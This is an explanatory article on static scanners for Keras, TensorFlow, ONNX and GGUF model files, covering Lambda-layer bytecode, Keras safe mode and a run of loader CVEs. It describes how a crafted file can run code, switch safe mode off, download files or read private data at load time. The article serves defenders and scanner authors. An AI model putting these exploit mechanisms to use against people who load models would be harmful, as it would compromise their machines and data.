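# Static scanning of Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and GGUF model files

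## What a static scanner reads in a model file

A static scanner for AI models is a program that reads a downloaded model file without loading it and reports anything in the file that could harm a computer that loads it. A model file (also called an artifact) is the file or folder in which someone distributes a trained model. The loader is the software that turns this file into a model ready to run. Many people download model files from public sites instead of training their own models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face Hub, one of the most popular of these sites, held over 2.1 million models.

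Attackers can publish on the same sites. By April 2025, Protect AI, a security company whose scanner runs on the Hub, had examined 4.47 million model versions and logged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite. That count is hard to interpret because a "suspicious" issue can be a harmless feature. How much a scanner can establish just by reading a file depends on the format and the kind of threat.

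Four widely used model formats are Keras (from a Python library for building neural networks), SavedModel (from Google's TensorFlow framework), ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange, for moving models between frameworks) and GGUF (for running language models with llama.cpp and related programs). Developers first built most scanners for a different format, pickle, which is Python's own format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code by design, so the danger is well known.

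### More than numbers

Most of a model file is weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training. To use them, a loader also needs a description of the model, which only some formats include. Digregorio and colleagues call a format self-contained if a single call to the loader can restore the whole model from it. With a weights-only file, the user has to get the model's code from somewhere else and trust that source.

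A self-contained file can hold several things besides weights. A Keras file has a JSON configuration that lists the model's layers and their settings. SavedModel and ONNX files hold a computational graph, the network of operations through which the model's data flows. Each kind of operation, such as matrix multiplication, is called an operator (TensorFlow also calls it an op). An ONNX file can also give paths to separate files that hold its weights. Some files contain small programs. A Keras Lambda layer is an arbitrary Python function supplied by the model's author, and a GGUF file can carry a chat template, a short program in the Jinja language that turns a conversation into the exact text given to a language model.

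A model file that stores no executable code can still be unsafe. A line of JSON can name an object for the loader to build, and if the loader builds whatever the line names, the line works as code. Developers often assume that a format is safe if it describes the model as data, but Digregorio and colleagues found that this assumption does not hold in Keras. Google's security team told the researchers in correspondence that "models are code". TensorFlow's security document, which the security company HiddenLayer quotes in *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), describes TensorFlow models as programs that may read and write files, use the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process.

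The same file can be dangerous in one version of a loader and harmless in the next, so people who write scanner rules have to know what each loader does with each part of a file. A less expressive format gives attackers fewer options. ONNX, for example, restricts a model to a limited set of predefined operators, although it also lets authors add their own.

### Load time and run time

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) divides the use of a model into loading, inference and training. At load time, the loader opens the file and builds the model in memory. At run time, the model processes inputs to make predictions (inference) or to adjust its weights (training).

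The difference between load-time and run-time attacks matters most to someone who only opens a file. If an engineer loads a model just to count its layers or convert it to another format, a load-time attack runs on her machine with her permissions, even though she never gives the model an input. A run-time attack never starts if she then deletes the file. Scanning after the first load is therefore too late to stop a load-time attack, even if the model is still far from deployment.

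Vendors sometimes label the same threat differently. TensorFlow's ReadFile operator reads the file at a given path. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* lists it as a danger at model load, while Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* lists it under run-time threats, though the same page later warns about code that executes on loading. HiddenLayer put the operator in the function that computes the model's output and saw the effect when running the model with an input, which supports the run-time label. A defender should treat these labels as a vendor's summary and check what the loader does.

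### The scanners and the formats they cover

ModelScan is an open-source command-line tool from Protect AI. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, version 0.8.8 covers TensorFlow's SavedModel format and Keras files in both the older HDF5 format and the newer .keras format, but the list of formats does not include ONNX or GGUF. Protect AI also built a commercial scanner, Guardian, and is now part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells model scanning as part of its Prisma AIRS product. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats*, last updated in October 2025, lists Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and GGUF.

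ModelAudit is another open-source tool, made by the startup Promptfoo. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to buy Promptfoo, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo's *ModelAudit* lists 44 scanners in version 0.2.45, including ones for all four formats. It rates the inherent risk of Keras, TensorFlow and ONNX files as medium and that of GGUF files as low.

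JFrog sells tools for storing and checking software. Its repository scanner, Xray, recognises all four formats. Its on-demand scanning command, still in beta, accepts Keras, SavedModel and GGUF files, but JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* does not mention ONNX.

| Scanner | Keras | SavedModel | ONNX | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
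| Palo Alto Networks (formerly Protect AI) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| JFrog Xray | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| JFrog on-demand scan (beta) | yes | yes | no | yes |

A "yes" in such a table can mean only that the scanner identifies the format. JFrog's *ML Models* describes two services within Xray. One checks models of the Hugging Face type for malicious content. The other, "generic model detection", only identifies a model's format, so that a company knows which models it has. An ONNX file can therefore be listed correctly in the company's inventory without any check for malicious content. Even a scanner that inspects a format may have a rule for one known danger in it and none for another.

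Most people encounter these scanners through the Hugging Face Hub. The Hub runs every file through a general malware scanner at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and also shows results from the Protect AI and JFrog scanners. Digregorio and colleagues found that a file's final label is the most severe one any scanner gave it. Another scanner can therefore catch a threat that one misses, but a single false positive (a harmless file reported as dangerous) can also decide the label.

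### The steps of a scan

A scanner first identifies the file's format. The extension is only a hint, since a name ending in .bin can belong to several different formats. A more careful scanner also reads the file's first bytes, where many formats have a fixed signature. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* describes this method. A scanner that gets the format wrong applies the wrong rules, or none. Digregorio and colleagues found one scanner on the Hub whose verdict on identical content changed with the file name. But in *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on renamed files from five malicious families, and the verdict stayed the same in all 15 comparisons.

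Next the scanner parses the container, decoding the outer packaging without building the model. A .keras file is a ZIP archive with the JSON configuration inside. Older Keras files use HDF5, a scientific format for large arrays. SavedModel and ONNX both use Protocol Buffers, Google's compact encoding for structured records, and a GGUF file has a binary block of named metadata entries. Parsing is itself risky because an attacker can craft an archive that unpacks to an enormous size and exhausts the scanner's memory. Promptfoo says that ModelAudit therefore limits the size and number of files in an archive and how deeply it follows nested archives.

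Parsing a model file is easy to confuse with loading it. JFrog's manual procedure for checking a suspect SavedModel starts by loading the model with TensorFlow to list its operators, even though JFrog describes loading as the dangerous step on the same page. A defender can list the same operators without loading the model by decoding the Protocol Buffers record directly, which is a true static scan.

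After opening the container, the scanner visits each layer in a configuration (including nested layers), each operator in a graph and each entry in the metadata. It applies its rules only to the parts it visits.

Scanners use both denylists, which name constructs to report, and allowlists, which name the only constructs to accept without a report. Palo Alto Networks reports ReadFile in a SavedModel because that operator is on a list of suspicious ones. It also reports any operator that is not a standard TensorFlow operator and any layer in a .keras file whose name is not among the standard Keras layers. Neither kind of list can replace the other, because an allowlist of standard operators lets ReadFile through, since it is one of them, and a denylist cannot include operators that do not exist yet. Both need updating as the frameworks change. Digregorio and colleagues criticise scanners' rules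 in general as reactive, because someone must already know of a technique before writing a rule for it.

A rule can be a presence check, which reports a construct wherever it occurs, or an argument check, which also reads the values given to the construct, such as a file path or function name. For Keras models with a Lambda layer, Palo Alto Networks has one threat category for cases where the scanner found no malicious code and another for cases where it detected code execution. JFrog's scanner is also meant to check more than presence. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code in model files is not always malicious, and JFrog's scanner parses the code it finds to judge how that code might be used.

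Last, the scanner assigns a severity, which reflects the vendor's policy as much as any measurement. ModelScan has four grades, from low to critical. Palo Alto Networks uses "suspicious" and "unsafe", and a sample report from November 2024 lists load-time and run-time findings under separate headings.

A scan can also end without a verdict. Lan and colleagues sort scan results into six categories, including "not applicable" (the scanner does not cover the format) and "incomplete" (it started but could not reach a verdict). Their benchmark includes none of the four formats discussed here, but the categories still apply. ModelScan returns a separate exit code when it finds no supported files, and ModelAudit reports when it has read only part of a file. But when Digregorio and colleagues uploaded attacks in a format that none of the Hub's scanners supported, Protect AI's scanner returned "No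 issue" and the Hub's final label was "Safe". Users should therefore check that a scanner covers the format before relying on a clean result.

### Four levels of question

A defender who looks at a suspicious construct in a model file can ask four things about it, and they get harder in this order:

1. Is the construct present?
2. What arguments does it receive?
3. What would it do when run?
4. Does the answer depend on something outside the file?

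A SavedModel's graph can read files for harmless reasons. For example, an image classifier that outputs a number for each kind of object might use ReadFile to open a list of names called labels.txt, so that it can print "tabby cat" instead of 281.

Any scanner that can parse a SavedModel will find a file-reading operator, because the operator's name appears in the graph. Lan and colleagues distinguish a dangerous capability from actual malice, and finding the operator establishes only the capability, in this case that the model can read a file. A scanner that checks only for the operator will therefore give the same report for a classifier that reads its list of cats from a file and a model that reads passwords.

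The arguments distinguish a harmless file read from a malicious one, provided that they are in the model file. If the author wrote the path into the graph as a fixed value, a scanner can read it and tell labels.txt from the path of a password file. JFrog says this check is necessary because many legitimate machine learning libraries use ReadFile. It also points out that users commonly supply the path at run time, for instance to tell the model which image to open, in which case the graph contains no path to check. A graph can also build a path from several pieces, which a scanner then has to combine.

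Knowing a file's path is not enough to tell what the model would do with its contents. The classifier puts the names into a lookup table and outputs one of them. In one of HiddenLayer's tests, the model returned the entire contents of a text file as its answer, which would be a leak if the file were private and a stranger were asking. Protect AI shows a scan report on a model that uses ReadFile and its counterpart WriteFile to copy cloud credentials to another place. The scanner therefore has to follow the data from one operator to the next, and data may take some of those routes only for certain inputs. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, argue that the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on its arguments and its effects at run time. In one of their examples, a program reads the Linux file describing the processor, and it may be detecting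 the hardware it runs on or gathering information for an attacker.

A scanner can read the whole graph and still be unable to tell whether opening labels.txt is harmful. The path is relative, so it refers to whatever file has that name in the directory where the program runs. On the author's machine that file is a list of animals, but on another it may be missing or be a link to something private, and whether the read succeeds also depends on the permissions of the process. None of this is in the model file, and a scanner on a hub's server has no access to the user's disk. It can report only that the model will try to open labels.txt and that someone should check what that file is on the machine that runs the model.

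## Keras Lambda layers: Python code inside a model's configuration

A Keras Lambda layer can contain a whole Python function, so a scanner has to check a small program rather than a value given to a known operator, as labels.txt was in the SavedModel example. Developers mostly use the layer for small steps that no standard layer performs, such as a custom comparison of two other layers' outputs. But the function can also read files, start other programs or use the network.

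### Where Keras stores the function

A .keras file is a ZIP archive with three main parts. The file config.json describes the model's layers and their settings, metadata.json records the Keras version and the save date, and model.weights.h5 holds the weights. Security advisories often call this the "Keras v3 format", which is confusing because the format is older than Keras 3. Digregorio and colleagues date it to Keras 2.11.

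The configuration is a tree of entries, most of which give a module, a class name and a set of options. *Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization*, from the AI bug bounty platform huntr, shows a harmless example. The outermost entry has the class Sequential, meaning a simple chain of layers, and its options include a list called "layers". The list has one member, a standard Dense layer with 64 units. The Dense layer's options contain another entry, for the object that sets the layer's starting weights.

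A Lambda layer is one more entry in this tree. In shortened form, with the code left out, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Lambda",
  "config": {
    "name": "my_layer",
    "function": {
      "class_name": "__lambda__",
      "config": {
        "code": "(encoded bytecode)",
        "defaults": null,
        "closure": null
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The "code" field holds the function's bytecode, the instructions into which Python translates source code before running it. JSON can hold only text, so Keras converts the bytecode to a string of bytes with Python's marshal module and then encodes those bytes as text with Base64. The other two fields hold the default values of the function's arguments and any values the function captured from the surrounding code. Keras 3 stores bytecode only for anonymous functions, which Python calls lambdas. For a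 named function, it stores a reference to code that must already be on the user's machine.

The older HDF5 format stores a model in a single file, usually with the extension .h5, which holds the weights as arrays and describes the layers in a JSON text called model_config. According to JFrog, model_config also contains a Lambda layer's code, in the same Base64 form. An .h5 file can also contain only weights, in which case it has no model_config and no layers for a scanner to check. Protect AI says ModelScan needs an optional component to read HDF5 files, so anyone who installs only the basic package should check the list of skipped files that the tool can print.

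A SavedModel folder made with Keras can describe the same model in two files. The main file holds the computational graph, and keras_metadata.pb holds each layer's configuration as JSON text inside a Protocol Buffers record. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* explains how to decode this record and extract a Lambda layer's bytecode without loading the model. A scanner that reads only the graph misses this bytecode. Keras 2 uses the metadata to rebuild the layers when it opens the folder, but Keras 3 no longer opens SavedModel folders as Keras models.

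Scanners should handle even the weights with some care. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0897* (2026) describes a .keras file of a few hundred kilobytes whose weights file declares an array of 50 million by 50 million numbers but stores only a few bytes. A Keras tool for editing model files tried to reserve memory for the full array. A scanner looking for Lambda layers in a .keras file can avoid this problem by not opening the weights file.

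### What the loader does with the bytecode

To rebuild a model, Keras works through the tree in the configuration. For each entry it finds the class with that name, builds whatever the entry contains and then creates the object itself. The source code of Keras treats an entry of the class `__lambda__` as a special case:

1. The loader checks whether safe mode is on. If so, it stops with an error.
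2. If safe mode is off, the loader turns the Base64 text back into bytes.
3. It turns the bytes into a Python code object, which contains the instructions, the constants they use and the names they refer to.
4. It adds the default values and the values from the surrounding code, and the result is an ordinary Python function.

None of these steps runs the function. Python runs it when Keras calls the layer, often before loading has finished. To connect the layers, Keras needs the shape of each layer's output. A standard layer can calculate this from its settings, but an arbitrary function has none. Unless the configuration states the output shape, Keras calls the function on a placeholder and gets the shape from the result. The function can therefore run before the user has given the model any input. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source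 software, describes an attack that only requires the victim to load the file.

A Lambda layer's function runs without a sandbox in the same Python process as Keras, with the same permissions. If it runs other code and then returns its input unchanged, the model's predictions stay correct, so testing a model's accuracy doesn't show whether its Lambda layers are safe.

TensorFlow's developers call converting Python functions to bytecode and back "unsafe" in *tfp.layers.util.serialize_function*, a documentation page for a related library.

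### CVE-2024-3660 and safe mode

HiddenLayer described code injection through Lambda layers in HDF5 files before the flaw had an official number. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, notified Google in January 2024. In April, CERT/CC published *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) under the number CVE-2024-3660, which refers to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2024-3660* (2024) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

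Google did not consider it a vulnerability because, in its view, TensorFlow's security document already warned users that models are programs. CERT/CC replied, in effect, that many users would not know this. Someone who loads a stranger's model with a trusted library may assume that only the library's code will run and that the model will only calculate a prediction. CERT/CC published the number to give these users a clear reason to update Keras.

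It recommended updating to version 2.13, which had introduced safe mode. Safe mode is a setting of the loading function, on by default, that makes Keras refuse to load a file containing lambda code. During loading, Keras stores the setting in a shared place so that it also applies to layers deep inside the model.

In safe mode, the loader rejects any model that contains a lambda. It doesn't examine the bytecode, so it blocks a function that doubles a number as well as one that deletes files. Keras warns anyone saving such a model that users will have to turn safe mode off to load it, and the error message those users see includes the setting to change. Someone with a harmless model must either rewrite it or disable the protection. People who have disabled it a few times for harmless models may well do so for a malicious one.

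The check in version 2.13 also covered only the .keras format, so updating did not protect users when they loaded old .h5 files. CERT/CC noted that Keras did not apply the check to HDF5 files or SavedModel folders, and advised users to prefer .keras for models from other people.

The HDF5 gap carried over into Keras 3. If a user loaded an .h5 file with safe mode explicitly switched on, Keras ignored the setting without warning. The documentation did say that the setting applied only to the newer format. But in the report that OSV reproduces, the reporter describes asking several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The sample was tiny and informal, though security researchers have good reason to read such documentation closely.

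Digregorio and colleagues first reported the problem they had found to Google's security team. The team declined to fix it and said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any longer. It also said it did not speak for the Keras developers, so the researchers contacted them directly. They had asked only for an error message when someone used safe mode with an old file. The Keras developers went further and, in version 3.11.3, extended safe mode to Lambda layers in HDF5 files.

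| Keras version | .keras file | HDF5 file | SavedModel folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2.13 | no check | no check | no check |
| 2.13 to the end of Keras 2 | refuses lambda code | no check | no check |
| 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | refuses lambda code | ignores safe mode | does not open as a Keras model |
| 3.11.3 and later | refuses lambda code | refuses lambda code | does not open as a Keras model |

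The second row of this table matters to companies that look for flaws by comparing version numbers. Tenable lists CVE-2024-3660 as affecting versions below 2.13. OSV lists the later entry for HDF5 files, CVE-2025-9905, as affecting versions from 3.0.0. Neither range includes the last versions of Keras 2, which load lambda code from HDF5 files without a check. A tool that relies on these two entries will report nothing for those versions.

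The problem has continued since the last row. Researchers have found ways around safe mode that need no stored bytecode, and the guard on bytecode has failed again. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481 keras* (2026) describes a mistake in Keras 3.14.0, in which the Lambda layer treated an unset value as if the user had switched safe mode off. The mistake affects programs that rebuild or copy layers outside the normal loading function. In August 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's entry listed no fixed version when it was last updated in July.

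A scanner should report lambda code whatever version of Keras its user has installed, because the person who downloads the file may pass it on to someone with an older version or switch safe mode off.

### Two layers with the same verdict

Scanners usually detect Lambda layers by checking whether the class name is present. Protect AI says ModelScan reads a file's bytes like a string and looks for signatures of unsafe code. In a Keras configuration, the useful signature is the word "Lambda". Searching for the name of a dangerous function would not work because the bytecode, including the names in it, is encoded in Base64.

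A model might have two Lambda layers, one that doubles its input and one that opens labels.txt and then passes its input on unchanged. Their entries in config.json have the same module, class name and fields. They differ in the layer's name, which the author can choose freely, and in a few dozen characters of Base64. A rule that checks the class name reports both layers with the same severity, and it would still report the model if the author deleted the file-opening layer.

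Palo Alto Networks' *keras-io / siamese-contrastive* records that the company's October 2024 scan labelled the model "suspicious" because it contained a Lambda layer. The model's name refers to a Siamese network, which puts two inputs through the same layers and compares the results, and a Lambda layer is a natural way to make that comparison. The label did not mean that the scanner had found anything harmful in the function, because Palo Alto Networks has a separate category for malicious Lambda code and the scan did not list the model there. Someone who saw only the word "suspicious" could easily have missed the difference. Researchers have measured how often such reports concern harmless layers, and the same question arises for Keras files that refer to existing functions.

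The rule is still useful because it takes little compute and correctly detects that a file contains a place for arbitrary code. Most models don't need a Lambda layer, so a company can refuse any model that has one and ask its author for a version with standard layers. CERT/CC gives model creators similar advice, and recommends that sites which distribute models either block files with such features or flag them for users. The rule is a problem only for those who need to accept some Lambda layers and reject others.

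### Reading the bytecode

The two functions look alike in Base64, but their bytecode is very different. A disassembler turns bytecode into a readable list of instructions without running it. A decompiler tries to reconstruct the source code. JFrog's *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* describes how analysts can find the Lambda layers in config.json, decode the Base64 text, decompile the bytecode with a tool such as pycdc, and read the result. JFrog says it extracts and decompiles the code of each Keras v3 model it analyses.

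For the two example layers, this is enough to tell them apart:

| What the scanner reads | Doubling layer | File-opening layer |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | Lambda | Lambda |
| Constants in the bytecode | the number 2 | includes the text "labels.txt" |
| Names of outside functions | none | open |
| Instructions | multiply, return | includes a function call |
| Verdict of the class-name rule | report | report |
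| Verdict after disassembly | arithmetic only | opens a file |

A scanner can establish that the doubling layer's function is harmless, which is stronger than finding nothing suspicious in it. The function contains no calls, imports or loops and refers to nothing outside itself, so it can only multiply its input by two and return the result. A scanner could accept every function that uses only a short list of arithmetic instructions on tensors (the arrays of numbers that pass between layers). It would also need size limits, because a calculation with enormous numbers can exhaust memory.

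Most useful functions do call other functions, however. A function that scales a list of numbers to a standard length might call a TensorFlow function. Its bytecode contains only the TensorFlow function's name, and the code that name refers to depends on the program that loads the model. A scanner can keep an allowlist of mathematical functions, but it has to list them individually, because allowing everything in TensorFlow would also allow the functions that read and write files.

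#### Differences between Python versions

Bytecode is an internal format that changes between Python versions. In Python 3.10, the doubling function contains an instruction called BINARY_MULTIPLY. Python 3.11 replaced this and the other arithmetic instructions with a single instruction, BINARY_OP, plus a number that selects the operation. It also changed the layout of the code object that contains the instructions. A disassembler that assumes the wrong version may fail or list instructions very different from those that would run.

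The bytecode in a Keras configuration lacks the version number found at the start of Python's own compiled files, and metadata.json records the Keras version but not the Python version. A scanner therefore has to try several Python versions and see which one gives a sensible result. It also needs its own decoder for the bytes, because Python's marshal module reads only the format of the Python version that is running, and its developers warn against using it on data from untrusted sources.

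These differences between Python versions also hinder attackers, because code saved under one version often fails to load under another. But an attacker who knows which version a company uses can save the file with that version. If a scanner cannot decode the bytecode, it should report that it reached no verdict on the code, and still report that the file contains a Lambda layer. These failures will happen regularly, because new Python versions usually come out before decompilers fully support them.

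#### Calls that the program assembles while running

Even with a perfect disassembler, the names in the bytecode may not include every function that the code will call, because Python can look up a function by a name in a string that the program builds as it runs. A scanner can then find the lookup but not the function's name. In simple cases it can work out the name, for example by joining two fixed strings, but not if part of the string comes from the model's input, the clock or a file on the user's disk.

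A scanner can report every such lookup. That is reasonable for Lambda layers, because a function that only transforms numbers rarely needs one. But like a check for the presence of a Lambda layer, this check can flag harmless code, since ordinary Python libraries also use these lookups. Code can also download more code and run it, in which case the model file doesn't contain the harmful part. A scanner can then report only that the function would download and run something, which is usually reason enough to reject a layer that is meant to do arithmetic.

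#### Why no checker can be perfect

Better tools can shrink these gaps, but Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that they can't close them completely. The theorem covers any question about what programs do when they run, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No program can answer such a question correctly for every program.

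No checker can correctly decide, for every function, whether it ever opens a file. Suppose a function searches for a number with some rare property, then opens a file when the search ends. Nobody knows whether it will end. The function opens a file only if it does, so a perfect checker's answer would also settle whether the search ends. The same method would work for any other calculation, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

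The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but not one that is right about most of the programs people write, and the doubling layer shows that some cases are easy. Any scanner will still have no answer for some functions, and its designer has to choose how it handles them. If the scanner accepts them, it will miss some attacks, and if it reports them, it will have false positives.

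For Lambda layers, the second choice has few drawbacks because their legitimate uses are simple. A scanner could accept functions it can show to be harmless and report all others, including those it can't decode. CERT/CC similarly suggests that framework designers allow only a safe subset of the language or run embedded code in a sandbox. An allowlist would have cleared the doubling layer and reported the one that opens labels.txt. It would not have determined whether opening labels.txt is harmful, since that depends on what is on the user's disk.

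### Models inside models

All of this assumes that the scanner has found every Lambda layer, but the "layers" list at the top of the configuration may not contain them all, because a Keras model can serve as a layer of another model. This is very common. Someone who wants to recognise types of mushroom, for instance, may take a large model that already recognises everyday objects and add two layers. The outer list then has three members, one of which is the large model, with a class name such as "Functional" and its own list of perhaps a hundred layers. A Lambda layer in the large model appears only in that inner list.

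Some standard layers also contain other layers. TimeDistributed applies an inner layer to each step of a sequence, such as each frame of a video, and Bidirectional runs an inner layer over a sequence in both directions. Both store the inner layer in its own field instead of in a list called "layers", so a scanner that checks only those lists will miss it.

In the Keras source code, the function that rebuilds an object calls itself for the objects nested inside it, in lists and named fields, at every depth. A scanner should therefore check every value in the configuration, whatever the field is called. It should look for the marker `__lambda__` as well as the class "Lambda", because the loader acts on that marker wherever it appears, and a model can use an anonymous function outside a Lambda layer, for example as its loss function.

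Searching the whole tree is easy to program and takes a fraction of a second for a normal model. The scanner needs a depth limit, because someone could nest a configuration deeply enough to crash the scanner. If it reaches the limit, it should report an incomplete scan instead of a clean one. Some current scanners don't search every level, so a clean result may cover only the outer layers. A defender can test a scanner by making a small model with the doubling layer inside an inner model and checking whether the scanner reports it.

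## Keras files that call existing Python functions

A Keras file can do harm without containing any bytecode. Its configuration can name a function that already exists on the user's computer, and the loader then finds the function and calls it with arguments from the file. A scanner that searches only for encoded Python code will miss this. The names are plain text, so a scanner can read them much more easily than bytecode, but it also needs a way to decide which are dangerous.

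### How a name becomes a function call

The loader uses the module and class name in a configuration entry to find code that is already installed. To rebuild a Dense layer with 64 units, it looks up Dense in keras.layers and creates the layer with 64 as an argument. Authors can also register their own classes, and TensorFlow's documentation page *tf.keras.utils.deserialize_keras_object* describes a "registered_name" field that holds the name of such a class.

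References to functions work in much the same way. For example, a Lambda layer can refer to the Keras function keras.ops.clip to keep a layer's outputs between 0 and 1. The Lambda layer's configuration gives the module, the function's name and, in the "arguments" field, the two limits. The file doesn't need to contain the function's code, because the function comes with Keras.

When Keras calls a Lambda layer, it passes the previous layer's output as the first argument and adds the named arguments from the file. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains that this can happen during loading, just as it can with embedded code. Whoever writes the file therefore chooses the function and most of its arguments.

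### CVE-2025-1550

Before version 3.9, the Keras loader accepted references to any module that Python could import, including the standard library, which has functions for starting programs and deleting files. Safe mode did not block these references because it checked for embedded lambda code, and files that used them had none.

Digregorio and colleagues found an attack that did not need a Lambda layer. Keras expected "class_name" to name a class, such as Dense, but if it named a function, Keras used that function as a layer without further checks. The function's arguments came from the part of the configuration that normally connects one layer's output to the next layer's input. In their demonstration, loading the model opened a command shell.

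JFrog and the researcher Peng Zhou independently reported a version that used a Lambda layer. It was harder to exploit because the called function's first argument always had to be a tensor, and few functions that expect a file name or a command will accept one. But JFrog found a standard library function that accepted the tensor and also took a second function as an argument. It called this second function on a list of values, so the second function's first argument did not have to be a tensor.

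The Keras developers released version 3.9 on 4 March 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) followed a week later. The new version checked the first part of the module name and accepted only Keras and three related packages. *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 under one version of the standard scoring system and 9.8 under another. It also lists only versions before 3.8.0 as affected, although the fix came in 3.9, so a tool that relied on this range would wrongly clear 3.8.0.

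According to Digregorio and colleagues, this was the first CVE for the .keras format or for safe mode. In January 2025, the developers had already fixed another flaw in the loader, an unsafe use of pickle in a rarely used weights format, but they didn't publish an advisory. Someone had reported that flaw to huntr almost a year earlier, apparently without success.

### Dangerous functions inside Keras

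Within days of version 3.9's release, JFrog showed that the fix was not enough, because some of Keras's own functions are unsafe to call with arbitrary arguments. One of them downloads a file from a web address and saves it in a chosen directory. Developers use it to fetch data, but an attacker could make a model file that calls it to replace a file trusted by the operating system or another program. Replacing such a file often lets the attacker run code, even though the model itself contains none.

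OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes this flaw, CVE-2025-8747, and appeared in August, five months after JFrog's article. Digregorio and colleagues had independently reported the same download problem as part of a larger attack. They also found a way to switch safe mode off from inside the file. A Lambda layer could call an internal Keras function that changes the safe mode setting during loading, and Keras then loaded the remaining layers without protection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) covers this second flaw.

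JFrog had suggested three remedies: an option to refuse every model with a Lambda layer, an audit of Keras's own functions to block the dangerous ones, and a user-defined list of functions that a Lambda layer may call. Keras 3.11.0 came closest to the audit. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the loader now requires an object from an imported module to be of a type that Keras can save, and it refuses several utilities by name.

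Some types that Keras can save are risky too. The layer TorchModuleWrapper lets a Keras model include a part written in PyTorch and stores that part as a pickle. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-368* (2026) reports that in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, a file with this layer could run arbitrary code despite safe mode. Another layer, TFSMLayer, loads a TensorFlow SavedModel from a path in the configuration. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462*, Keras 3.13.0 did this even in safe mode, so an attacker's SavedModel could run code when the user made a prediction. A scanner that examined only the .keras file would find the path but not the SavedModel.

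### Files that make Keras read other files

A Keras file can also make the loader read private data without running any of the attacker's code. The StringLookup layer converts words to numbers using a vocabulary, which can be given as a list or as the path of a file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025) describes two attacks that used this path and worked even in safe mode. If a malicious file gave the path of a private document, Keras read the document during loading and made its contents part of the model. If the file gave a web address instead, the server loading the model sent a request to that address, which could be one that only machines inside the company's network can reach.

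Checking the argument works well for this layer. A scanner can accept the argument if it is a list of words and report it if it is a path. Some harmless models will also contain a path, which creates the same difficulty as with labels.txt.

The weights file can also point to other files, because HDF5's external storage feature lets an array keep its numbers in a separate file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) explains that Keras followed these pointers when it loaded weights, so a model could fill its weights with bytes from any file the process could read. Safe mode didn't prevent this because it covers only the rebuilding of objects. The attacker still needs a way to get the data back. The bytes affect the model's predictions and remain in any copy the user saves, so the danger is greatest for services that load strangers' models and return the results to them.

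The developers needed several attempts to close this gap. Version 3.12.1 refused external links in HDF5 files, according to NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1*, a copy of the release notes. But this first fix did not check for virtual datasets, an HDF5 feature that assembles one array from pieces of arrays in other files. Version 3.14.1 blocked virtual datasets and extended the checks to old .h5 model files, according to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.14.1*. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists another flaw in versions up to 3.14.0, in which a tool for editing model files and a function for loading weights bypassed the new checks.

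A scanner has to open the weights file to find these pointers. It can list them without following them or reserving memory for the arrays. An ordinary model keeps its weights in its own file, so reporting every pointer to another file should cause few false positives.

### Where the current version stands

Keras lists 3.15.1 as its latest release. These are the main loading flaws and the versions that fixed them:

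| Flaw | What a malicious file could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | call functions from any Python module | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | call Keras's download function | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9906 | switch off safe mode during loading | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | run Lambda code from an HDF5 file despite safe mode | 3.11.3 |
| PYSEC-2026-368 | run code through TorchModuleWrapper | 3.11.3 |
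| CVE-2025-12058 | read a local file or web address as a vocabulary | 3.12.0 |
| CVE-2026-1669 | read a local file as weights | 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | run Lambda code if safe mode is unset | 3.15.0 |

The last version number comes from Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, which lists all 3.x versions before 3.15.0 as affected.

Excluding duplicates, GitLab lists one Keras advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026. The increase may only mean that more researchers are looking for flaws. No advisory lists version 3.15.1 as affected, but some list only the version in which a researcher found the flaw, so it is unclear whether or when the developers fixed it.

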